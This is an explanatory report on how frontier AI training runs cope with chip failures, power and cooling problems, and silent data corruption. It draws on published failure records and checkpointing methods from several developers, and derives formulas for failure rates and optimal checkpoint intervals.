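# How resilient frontier AI training runs are to power, cooling and hardware disruption

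## What a frontier training run needs in order to keep going

A training run turns an untrained neural network into a working AI model by repeatedly adjusting the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs, using a large body of data. A frontier run aims to produce one of the most capable models of its day. It uses accelerators, which are processors for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Models such as Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5 took clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators running continuously for weeks or months, according to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that carries data between such chips, and several developers are now racing to build clusters of more than 100,000.

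A training run's resilience is its ability to keep making progress, or to resume, when a chip breaks, the power supply falters, the cooling stops or a whole site goes offline. Developers care about resilience because idle accelerators are expensive. Policymakers who expect a power shortage, an accident or a government order to slow frontier AI need to know how long it would interrupt a run.

### One training step

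Training proceeds in steps. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step takes about 20 seconds on Meta's largest clusters. At that pace, a run completes about 4,300 steps in an uninterrupted day.

The model is far too large for one chip, so many accelerators hold it between them, each with a piece. A group that holds one full copy is a data-parallel replica, and in Meta's design it consists of thousands of GPUs. At the start of a step each replica takes its own share of the training data, runs it through its copy of the model and measures the error in the output. It then works backwards through the model to compute a gradient: one number for every weight, giving the direction and the amount by which a change in that weight would alter the error. Next the replicas exchange their gradients and combine them. If there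 are N replicas and g₁ to g_N are their gradients, the simplest form of the update is

w_new = w_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where w stands for the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the adjustment. The optimizers that developers use in practice also keep running averages of earlier gradients. These averages are the optimizer's state, and a run needs them as well as the weights if it is to carry on where it stopped. Every replica applies the same update, so all copies of the model are identical again when the next step begins.

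In synchronous training, no replica can update the model until it has the gradients from every replica. When one accelerator dies, its replica is missing a piece of the model and cannot finish its gradient, so tens of thousands of healthy chips sit idle. A slow chip also delays the others, because each step lasts as long as its slowest participant. Salpekar and colleagues explain that communication libraries typically fix the list of participants at start-up, so replacing one machine forces all the others to reconnect. Faults that are rare in any one component become routine in a large cluster. *MCCL* cites an estimate that if each network link in a 100,000-GPU cluster lasted five years on average, the first failure would still come within half an hour.

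The formula still works with N − 1 gradients, though the step uses slightly less data. Google and Meta have both built systems that keep training this way while the missing part recovers. But most large training systems still require every accelerator to be working at once.

A synchronous training run can span several buildings. Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously on several 8,960-TPU blocks in more than one data centre, according to its report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Meta's engineers consider multiple buildings unavoidable above 100,000 GPUs. In their network, the delay between GPUs in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack, so they keep each replica of the model inside one building and exchange only gradients between buildings. Spreading a run across buildings gives it access to more power than one building can supply, but a fault in any building stops the whole run unless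 the software can drop a replica and continue.

The steps above describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large, fixed collection. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, so the run also depends on machines that generate and score the attempts. These machines need not stay synchronized with the ones that update the weights.

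### Checkpoints and effective training time

An interruption is any event that stops a training job, whether planned, such as scheduled maintenance, or unplanned, such as a chip failure. To continue afterward, the run needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's state. It resumes from the last checkpoint and must repeat any steps completed since then. Saving checkpoints more often reduces this repeated work but uses more resources, so developers have to choose how often to save. A durable checkpoint is kept on storage that would survive the loss of the cluster, ideally at another site.

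Restart time is the time from the interruption until the job is training at full speed again. In that time, staff or software must find the fault, bring in a replacement machine, reconnect the accelerators and load the checkpoint.

Effective training time combines these losses into one number, defined as the share of elapsed time in which the run makes progress that it keeps. Suppose a run is active for 22 hours out of 24 but spends one of those 22 hours repeating steps lost in a failure. It has kept 21 hours of progress, so its effective training time is 21/24, or 87.5%. Counting all the time the run was active would give 22/24, or nearly 92%.

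Companies do not all measure productive training time in the same way. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, divides it by total elapsed time in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Google reports goodput. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives the example of a system that spends 10% of its time recovering from failures and so has a goodput of 0.9 times its normal throughput. The same paper puts the goodput of the Gemini 2.5 run at 93%, but *Gemini 2.5* itself reports that the TPUs were computing for 93.4% of the time. Under that wording, computing might include repeated steps and steps run at reduced speed, and Google's cluster ran at about 97% of its normal throughput whenever a failed part was out of service. A difference of two or three percentage points between two companies may therefore come only from how they measure.

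### From the grid to the chip and out again

A run also needs continuous power and cooling. Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage, and transformers in a substation lower the voltage. The power then passes through or alongside an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a system of batteries and electronics that carries the load for seconds or minutes when grid power fails. This is usually meant to give backup generators, most of them diesel, time to start. From there the power goes to the racks, the cabinets that hold the computers. One of Nvidia's current racks contains 72 GPUs, and one of Google's contains 64 TPUs and the 16 host computers that manage them. Power supplies in or near the rack lower the voltage again to a level the chips can use.

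Nearly all the electricity a training run uses ends up as heat. In dense racks, a liquid coolant absorbs this heat through metal plates on the chips and transfers it to a second loop, filled with water, which carries it out of the building. Outdoors, chillers, cooling towers or banks of large fans release it into the air. Some operators do without most of this equipment. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, for example, relies on direct air cooling.

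The data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings, each with about 103 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a best estimate of 147 MW for the total capacity of each building. The difference of 44 MW covers cooling, conversion losses and lighting, which at full load add more than 40% to the power that the computing equipment uses. The site has two substations, one of 200 MW and one of a gigawatt, and gas turbines that generate power on site.

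Operators have often sized their backup generators to carry a data centre's peak load, but Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. A training run at a site with less backup may not be able to continue at full speed through a long outage.

### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI tracked 99 AI data centres at the end of November 2026. The table lists the five largest by IT power, the power capacity available to the computing equipment alone. It gives computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (an older model) that would match the site's peak performance.

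| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Sites that use newer, more powerful chips have fewer of them. Abilene has about 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, and the older B200s in its first two buildings bring the total to roughly 400,000. A securities filing lists three batches of processors, totaling at least 440,000, for Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches that count to the site in June, when it had 946 MW. At the same ratio of chips to computing capacity, the site would have nearly 600,000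 by late November. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, which are much less powerful than Nvidia's. The head of Amazon's cloud business put their number at about 500,000 in October 2025, when the site had 398 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. If the later buildings use the same chip, the site now has roughly 1.3 million.

These figures are estimates of capacity. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, which would be about 750 to 1,000 MW for the computing equipment at Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about four in five estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking also changes quickly. New Carlisle was first at the start of November. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled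 every ten months since mid-2024.

A site's chip count is an upper limit on how many chips a training run could use there. Three companies share Colossus 2, and operators divide their chips between training, experiments and inference (answering users' requests). The share that an actual run uses is seldom public.

### Lost work, lost time and lost equipment

A failure in this chain can set back the run's progress, delay its schedule or damage the machines, and these three kinds of harm have very different remedies.

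Lost work is the progress a run must repeat after a disruption, which is everything since the newest surviving checkpoint. If that checkpoint is recent and accessible, the loss may be minutes of computation. If every copy was on the cluster and the cluster burned down, the run would have to start over.

Lost time is time when the cluster is not training, but the model keeps what it has learned. Anthropic has routinely accepted such losses. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Anthropic was using part of Project Rainier, the Amazon cluster that includes New Carlisle, for training runs in the evening and pausing them during the day, when demand for inference rose. A run on that schedule loses much of each day, but as long as it saves its state before each pause, it loses no work and only finishes later.

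Lost equipment, meaning chips, transformers or cooling plant, has to be repaired or replaced. How long that takes depends on manufacturing, delivery and construction, and having a checkpoint does not shorten it. The first building at Abilene took 16 months to go from cleared land to full operation, and that was fast construction on an open site. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a large AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including about $26 billion for servers and networks.

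A disruption can cause losses of equipment, time and training progress, and a large loss of one can come with little loss of another. When a GPU fails, the developer loses one part, the time needed to restart and the steps since the last checkpoint. If the developer is ordered to cut power consumption and has enough warning to save a checkpoint, it loses only time. A serious fire might destroy billions of dollars' worth of machines but very little training progress, provided that a durable checkpoint exists elsewhere and the developer has other accelerators to load it on. How dramatic an incident looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it acts as a brake, meaning a disruption that delays the most capable AI systems by months. An incident acts as a brake only if the developer loses more time or equipment than it can make up with its remaining capacity.

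### Who publishes what

Meta gives the most detail. Salpekar and colleagues list what interrupted a job on about 32,000 GPUs, component by component, and time each stage of a restart on up to 98,000 GPUs. ByteDance describes how its engineers detect and handle faults, including "implicit" ones, where no error message identifies the faulty machine. Both companies were presenting their own systems, so they had a reason to emphasise the problems those systems solve, but their counts and timings are the best available. Google has disclosed less. For Gemini 2.5, it gave the share of time spent computing and said the rest was split about equally between automatic reconfigurations and rare cases in which these failed, but it did not say how many failures there were. IBM and Microsoft have also analysed faults in their AI clusters, as *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes in a survey of this literature.

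Public information about OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI mostly concerns the size of their sites. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI is less sure of its figure for Anthropic. How much of a given site each developer uses is often secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes public information on the buildings as often incomplete or opaque, and examines what observers can learn from satellite images. These images can show new chillers but not whether a training job has crashed, so the evidence on how often runs stop, and for how long, comes almost entirely from what a few companies have chosen to report about themselves.

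## How often hardware fails, and which parts

The best-known record of failures in a large training run comes from Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those interruptions, mainly for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected, or about one every 3.1 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* cites 2.78 hours between hardware failures, but that is the average interval for all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

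Clusters differ in size, so a fairer unit for comparing them is GPU-hours per failure: the number of GPUs, times the hours they ran, divided by the number of failures. For Llama 3 this gives

16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours / 419 failures ≈ 50,000 GPU-hours

At that rate, one GPU running alone would have an unexpected interruption about every six years. The 419 failures include faults in cables, host computers and software as well as GPUs, so six years is not the lifespan of a GPU.

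Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419, and faults in high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory beside each GPU's processor, caused another 72. A reader repeats these counts in a comment under Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. The commonly quoted percentages are less reliable. For example, *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) repeats Meta's published figure of about 30% for GPU faults, but 148 of 419 is 35%.

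### What changed at Meta between 2024 and 2026

Salpekar and colleagues report that a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the usual number for H100 machines, Llama 3's rate was 3.8, and the newer job stopped every 2.6 hours, or once per 83,000 or so GPU-hours. The newer job had twice as many GPUs as Llama 3 but stopped only slightly more often. Its effective training time was 95–97%, while Meta reported a little over 90% for Llama 3.

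Meta sorted the interruptions by cause:

| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 155 |
| PCIe devices | 122 |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 |
| Software bugs | 48 |
| Host maintenance | 42 |
| Operating-system kernel faults | 39 |
| System reboots | 38 |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 |
| Network switches and cables | 36 |
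| Solid-state drives | 30 |
| On-chip GPU memory | 8 |
| Unknown | 7 |
| System memory | 2 |
| System cooling | 2 |
| GPU thermal interface and sensor | 1 |
| Total | 678 |

Faulty GPU computation used to be the top cause of interruptions. Meta says it fell to fourth place because of work on specific failure modes and aggressive isolation of faulty GPUs. Some GPU faults may now be counted under PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its GPUs, drives and network cards. The PCIe row includes GPUs that reported uncorrectable errors. But even if all 122 PCIe interruptions count as GPU faults, the combined rate is less than half the rate of GPU faults in Llama 3.

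Memory became the leading cause of interruptions mostly because other parts improved. Its share rose from 17% to 23%, but by the same calculation, its rate per GPU-hour fell by about a fifth. Newer memory is not necessarily more reliable, though. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting jobs without replacing hardware, cites a production study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on H100s as on the older A100s. The H100s in that study had 2.4 times as much memory, which may explain much of the difference.

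System cooling accounts for only two of the 678 interruptions, and no category is specific to power. The count weights every interruption equally, regardless of how long it lasted or how many machines it affected, so it is good evidence about which parts fail often but weak evidence about rare events that stop a whole building.

### Records from other operators

ByteDance's paper reports much larger totals for its whole platform: 38,236 explicit failures, which come with an error message or exit code that helps locate the fault, and 5,948 implicit ones, such as a job that hangs. The introduction gives these totals just before the paper's headline result, an effective training time of up to 97% on 9,600 GPUs, but they do not describe that one job. The underlying table covers 778,135 training jobs over three months, and its rows add up to slightly more, 39,687 explicit and 6,096 implicit failures.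 The implicit totals differ by exactly the 148 cases in which a calculation produced an invalid number, but the paper does not explain the gap in explicit failures. It also gives no GPU-hours for these jobs, so the totals cannot be converted into a failure rate.

The paper counts resolved incidents in two production jobs on the 9,600-GPU cluster. The first job, which lasted three months, had 175. Engineers changing code or data caused 20 of these, which leaves 155 failures, or roughly one per 130,000 GPU-hours. The second, which lasted one month, had 94 failures by the same count, or one per 74,000 GPU-hours. It trained a mixture-of-experts model, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network, and ByteDance attributes the higher failure rate to custom optimisations in the code. Both rates probably understate failures, because the table has no entry for those resolved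 by retrying. Across 19 large jobs, retries resolved 22.7% of failures.

*Leto* treats those retries as evidence that a job can fail while its hardware remains usable. For example, an uncorrectable memory error may kill one process on a GPU that can then run a replacement process without a reset. The paper also cites a 256-GPU study in which restarting the processes would resolve 73% of failures. Most of the events in these records therefore delay training without using up a spare part.

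Causes are also harder to establish than symptoms. In one month of ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, 62 failures appeared as illegal memory accesses, which look like a GPU fault, but user code caused 41 of them. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) attributes 41% of maintenance tickets from another ByteDance cluster, with over 1,000 GPUs, to hardware, 46% to software and 13% to the facility or its environment. The facility share is far above the handful of cooling faults in Meta's table, though a ticket doesn't necessarily mean that a job stopped.

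The most detailed record from a small cluster is *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) by Lablup, a company that makes software for managing GPU clusters. Over 55 days, the cluster's 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs had 17 failures, or one per 39,000 GPU-hours. With so few failures, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 24,000 to 67,000 GPU-hours per failure. Faults in NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, caused five of the failures. Lablup also searched 751 monitoring metrics for warning signs before ten of the GPU failures and found none that worked consistently across failure types.

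Some machines in Lablup's cluster kept working but slowed down. Such faults often produce no error code, so they don't appear in a list of interruptions. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of the larger jobs had slow components and finished 35% late on average. Another study it cites found that slow workers wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours, mainly because work was divided unevenly and to a lesser extent because of hardware. Network congestion can also cause slowdowns, and *MCCL* cites an average duration of 72 minutes for these.

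### Rack-scale systems

Older Nvidia servers joined eight GPUs by NVLink. A GB300 NVL72 joins 72 across a whole rack, using 18 switch chips that each connect to every GPU, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). A fault in the shared equipment can therefore affect many more GPUs at once. As of August 2025, nobody had completed a large training run on the preceding generation, the GB200 NVL72, because the software was immature and operators were still working through reliability problems, according to SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*.

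The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection gives the first detailed figures for training on GB300 GPUs. The company's pre-training run used 6,144 of them and had 103 recoveries in 20.2 days of use, or one every 4.7 hours. That is about 29,000 GPU-hours per recovery, the worst rate in any of these records.

The racks can have caused only part of that. The failures included expired login credentials and trouble with the shared file storage, as well as faulty NVLink switches, network cards and GPU memory. But Reflection found that how often interruptions occurred depended more on the cluster than on its own training software. Several power events also made its entire fleet unusable, and the company attributes most sudden crashes of individual machines to power faults.

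The run's effective training time was 77%, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. Reflection relaunched the job for the last fifth of the training steps with several fixes, including better hardware checks and different alert thresholds, and effective training time rose to 92.3%. Because the hardware was the same, much of the earlier loss must have come from how Reflection ran it.

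Reflection also keeps spare GPUs in case machines fail. It uses only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the main job and gives the other eight lower-priority work until it needs them. This keeps a rack in service when one or two of its 18 machines fail.

CoreWeave's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Benchmark Results* reports 3.66 days between failures for 1,024 GPUs of the older generation, or about 90,000 GPU-hours. CoreWeave rents out GPUs, so this is a vendor's figure for its own product, but it is close to Meta's latest rate.

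| Cluster | GPUs | Failures counted | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 H100 | 419 | 51,000 |
| Meta (2026) | about 32,000 | 678 | 83,000 |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 Hopper | 155 | 130,000 |
| ByteDance, one-month job | 9,600 Hopper | 94 | 74,000 |
| CoreWeave | 1,024 H100 | not given | 90,000 |
| Lablup | 504 B200 | 17 | 39,000 |
| Reflection | 6,144 GB300 | 103 | 29,000 |

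The two clusters with newer chips have the lowest figures. Each operator uses its own definition of a failure, so the table cannot show whether the chips are the cause. New hardware may also become more reliable as operators learn its faults, as Meta's did.

### Why larger clusters stop more often

Suppose that every GPU, together with its share of the cables, servers and software, fails at the same constant rate, and that one failure has no effect on the chance of another. The rates then add up. If M is the number of GPU-hours per failure and G is the number of GPUs, the average time between failures is

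T = M / G

Doubling the number of GPUs in a cluster halves the average time between failures. The chance of running for t hours without any failure is e^(−Gt/M), where G is the number of GPUs and M is the average number of GPU-hours per failure. If M is 50,000, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs has a 73% chance of running for an hour without a failure, and a cluster of 100,000 has a 14% chance.

The next table applies the formula to three failure rates: roughly Reflection's, Llama 3's and that of Meta's more recent job.

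| GPUs | 30,000 GPU-hours per failure | 50,000 | 83,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 hours | 50 hours | 83 hours |
| 16,000 | 1.9 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1 million | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |

Published projections fall within this range. Lablup cites an estimate of one failure about every 30 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a projection of one every 14 minutes at 131,072 GPUs, based on the record of Meta's clusters.

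Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of one interruption every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but the rate from their smaller job, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, would mean one every 50 minutes. They call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and do not explain the difference. The largest clusters may fail more often per GPU, for instance because they need more network equipment to connect several buildings. The 18-minute figure may also count failures that the smaller job's rate leaves out. Until Meta explains the discrepancy, any interval between 18 and 50 minutes is plausible for a cluster of this size.

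Network links alone should fail much less often than once every half hour, the estimate in *MCCL*. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites Alibaba's measurement that 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month. With 100,000 such links, that is one failure every 13 hours. The switch and cable faults in Meta's table imply a similar rate, about one every 16 hours at 100,000 GPUs.

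No developer has published failure data from a run on a million accelerators. At Llama 3's failure rate, such a run would have a failure every three minutes, or about every nine training steps at Meta's pace of 20 seconds per step. Meta's full restarts take up to ten minutes with 100,000 accelerators, so a job that had to restart completely after each failure would make almost no progress. Meta's fault-tolerant training method is meant to solve this problem.

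### Where failures are not independent

The formula works well for ordinary faults. Reflection's run offers a rough test. After a restart, the job typically took about 50 minutes to return to full speed, and 19 of the run's 103 crashes came before it had done so. If crashes came at random with an average gap of 4.7 hours, about 17 would fall within 50 minutes of a restart.

ByteDance also assumes that machines fail independently when it decides how many spares to keep ready. It estimates each machine's daily chance of failure and keeps enough spares to cover all but the worst 1% of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines, that means four spares. But a network switch failure can disconnect 32 machines at once, and the company had to add this case to its simulations separately.

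Several kinds of fault break the assumption. Some machines are much worse than others. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times that operators excluded a server from a job, though exclusions reflect the operators' judgement as well as confirmed defects. Removing a few bad machines can therefore improve the whole cluster's record. Identical parts can also share a flaw. At Meta, a firmware bug made a growing number of solid-state drives stop accepting new data. A manufacturing defect that escapes testing could also affect a whole batch of chips.

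Failures in shared infrastructure can affect many more machines than the failure of a single part. Reflection's power events shut down its entire fleet, and a single large fault during its reinforcement-learning run disabled several racks. How often such events happen can't be estimated by adding up the failure rates of individual GPUs. A developer with enough spares for months of ordinary failures could still lose the use of all its machines in one power event.

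Failure rates can also change over time. ByteDance saw more failures late in its long runs. It attributed the increase partly to new code for training on longer texts and partly to the cluster becoming more vulnerable after prolonged use.

### Silent data corruption

A failing part usually stops the job, but in silent data corruption the hardware produces wrong numbers without raising an error, and training continues. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces lasting faults of this kind to three sources: manufacturing defects that pass factory tests, weak circuits that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. Some defects slow a signal slightly, so the chip reads the wrong value only at certain temperatures, voltages or clock speeds. Cosmic rays can also cause a one-time bit flip without damaging the chip.

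The size of the error depends on which bit changes. Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, with separate bits for the digits and the exponent. Changing a digit bit makes a small difference, but one wrong exponent bit can turn 3.141 into 3,248. Each training step sums the gradients from all replicas, so a bad gradient from one replica gives every copy of the model the same wrong adjustment. Because the copies still match, comparing them afterwards would not reveal the error.

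Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two while it trained the original Gemini. In Meta's more recent job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven host machines. Each machine interrupted the job about five times on average before Meta dealt with it. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 consecutive numbers among the model's 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and found the fault there.

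To test how much harm an unnoticed chip fault would do, Tyagi and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the circuits of an H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then took the patterns that the chip's own protections had missed and reproduced them in 7,664 complete training runs of two small models, with one faulty GPU among 16. Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the number format, produced a model that predicted text about as well as one from a fault-free run. Faults that struck in 1% of training steps or fewer did no measurable harm to text prediction, and damage began at 5%.

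The remaining runs crashed or produced worse models. In BF16, a 16-bit format that Reflection used for most of Beam's weights, 27% of the smaller model's runs crashed, and 6% finished with a clearly worse model. A common safeguard, which skips a training step when the measured error becomes an invalid number, prevented many of the crashes but missed faults that produced wrong but valid numbers. In some runs the weights drifted steadily away from their proper values while the training curve looked normal, and some of the resulting models scored lower on language tests.

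These proportions may not apply to a frontier run. The larger of the two models had 355 million parameters. One bad GPU among 16 also contributes a far greater share of the combined gradient than one among 32,000, though the larger cluster has more chips that might be faulty.

To find such a chip, Meta makes a server repeat the same short piece of training with every source of variation switched off. A healthy machine produces identical checkpoints each time. ByteDance divides its machines into groups and repeats part of the training in each, then divides them along different lines and repeats the test. If one group fails each time, the faulty machine is the one that belongs to both failing groups. ByteDance needed this method for only 1.23% of failures in its large jobs, but Nvidia's diagnostic tool had caught only 70% of silent-corruption cases in ByteDance's clusters. ByteDance took 71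 minutes on average to resolve an invalid-number incident, compared with a minute and a half for an ordinary GPU software error.

Researchers are trying to catch the errors during training instead. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look for suspicious updates and recompute the latest step, which reduced the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (2026) checks calculations before each update. It detected 71% of the faults that its developers inserted into one small model and 63% in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps, but it missed more than half of the faults that changed only ten numbers.

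Missed errors also make a run's checkpoints less useful. If a chip has been corrupting the model for days, the checkpoints from those days may contain the damage. The developer then has to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault began, if it has kept one.

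## How progress is saved, and what saving costs

A checkpoint consists mostly of the weights and the optimizer's state. The GPUs usually calculate with a copy of the weights rounded to two bytes each, while the optimizer keeps a more precise copy, because very small numbers would vanish in the rounded one. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 14 bytes per weight: two for the rounded copy, four for the precise copy and four for each of the optimizer's two running averages.

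At that rate, a checkpoint for a model with 70 billion weights takes up 980 GB, which matches the figure in *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). Reflection's Beam has 501 billion weights, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the size of its pre-training checkpoint as 7.7 terabytes (TB), or about 15 bytes per weight. The finished model needs only the rounded weights, which would take up about 1 TB.

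The checkpoint also records how far the run has got through its training data. Meta's engineers require each batch of data to go through training exactly once, so a restarted job has to know where it stopped. This record is tiny, and Salpekar and colleagues write it for all GPUs into a single file at every step, but they save the weights and optimizer state only every 100 steps. Every replica holds the same weights, so only one of the 10 to 20 has to write them.

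The state of a reinforcement learning run is harder to save. Beam's checkpoints in that phase were 14.5 TB, and Reflection saved one every two steps, so a failure in the machines that update the weights erased at most two steps of progress. But the checkpoints didn't include the model's unfinished attempts at tasks, which were on other machines. When one of those machines failed, the attempt had to start again from the original prompt. Reflection lost about 7% of the groups of attempts in one batch when a fault took down several racks, which it considered acceptable.

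### Saving while training continues

The simplest way to save is to stop training, write the checkpoint and resume. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports that when a job training a model of 256 billion weights on 16,384 GPUs did this after every step, each save stopped training for 13 seconds and the job ran at 43% of its normal speed. When all GPUs wait for a checkpoint at once, a data centre's power consumption can also change by tens of megawatts in an instant, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

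Large runs now commonly save asynchronously, copying the data out while training continues. The software can safely copy the weights during a step because they change only at the end of it.

Reflection's system pauses training briefly between two steps to list what needs saving and start copying it from the GPUs to each server's main memory. The next step then begins, but the software waits for the copy to finish before the optimizer changes any weights, because otherwise the checkpoint would mix old weights with new ones. A separate program on each server writes the copy to storage while training continues. If the storage system hangs, training can continue, and if the training job crashes, the program can still finish writing the checkpoint already in memory.

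That separation matters because storage systems fail too. ByteDance counted 1,104 errors from its shared file system in three months of training jobs, and Reflection's storage became slow or unreachable several times.

Developers disagree about how much asynchronous saving slows a run. Reflection calls the overhead negligible. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that on consumer graphics cards, a background save made a training step take seven times as long, because it competed for the connection between the GPU and main memory. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), asynchronous saving can be even slower than pausing training to save if the software moves the pieces of a model one at a time and makes training wait for them.

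### The best interval between checkpoints

To find the best interval, suppose that each save pauses training for a time c and that the run saves once every t. It uses g GPUs, and each one fails at a rate of λ. The run then spends a share c/t of its time on saving. Failures arrive at a rate of gλ, and since a failure is equally likely at any moment between two saves, it destroys t/2 of work on average. The share of time lost is therefore

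L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

Lengthening the interval reduces c/t but increases gλt/2. The minimum lies where the slope is zero:

dL/dt = −c/t² + gλ/2 = 0, which gives t = √(2c/(gλ))

Putting this interval back into the formula gives a loss of √(2cgλ), half of it from saving and half from repeated work.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives the formula this way and notes that Young had published an equivalent result in 1974. Daly later refined it to account for recovery time, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) explains. The simple version assumes that failures are much further apart than checkpoints. Engineers still use it. For example, *Leto* used it in 2026 to set the checkpoint intervals for the systems it tested.

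Epoch AI applies the formula to Llama 3 405B. It counts 12 bytes for each of the 405 billion weights, or 4,860 GB in total, leaving out the rounded copy. Meta's storage could write 2 TB per second, so a save would take 2.43 seconds. With 16,384 GPUs and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the best interval between saves is just under 4 minutes, and the run loses about 2.1% of its time.

If the storage were about 25 times slower, each save would pause training for a minute. The best interval between saves would rise to 19 minutes, and the share of training time lost would rise to 10.5%. The table shows both cases for 100,000 GPUs with the same failure rate.

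| Pause per save | GPUs | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.43 seconds | 16,384 | 3.9 minutes | 2.1% |
| 1 minute | 16,384 | 19 minutes | 10.5% |
| 2.43 seconds | 100,000 | 1.6 minutes | 5.2% |
| 1 minute | 100,000 | 7.7 minutes | 26% |

These losses do not include the time it takes to restart after each failure.

The formula uses the length of the pause, which can be much shorter than the save. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes that on large systems the full save takes several minutes in the background but typically pauses the job for only seconds. The length of the full save still limits how often a run can save. In Meta's system for training recommendation models, described in *Check-N-Run* (2020), a new checkpoint could not begin until the previous one had finished or engineers had cancelled it. Hundreds of clusters shared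 the network and storage, and Meta settled on one checkpoint every 30 minutes. Epoch AI got its figure of 2.43 seconds by assuming that a single run can use the storage's full speed.

A developer only needs to get close to the best interval. Doubling or halving it raises the loss by only a quarter, and tripling it raises the loss by two thirds. This leeway helps because nobody knows the failure rate in advance. Google's *Boost Training Goodput* argues that the right interval is often impossible to predict, and recommends saving continuously instead.

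### Intervals that developers have used

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, typically saved its training progress every 5 minutes. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) reports that a hardware failure therefore erased at most 5 minutes of progress, and that each save took only a few seconds because each server could write more than 10 GB per second to the cluster's own file system.

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same formula and reports that Ant Group, another Chinese company, saved its trillion-parameter model Ling-1T every 48 minutes during training. That interval would be the best choice if, for example, the job failed once a day and each save paused it for 48 seconds.

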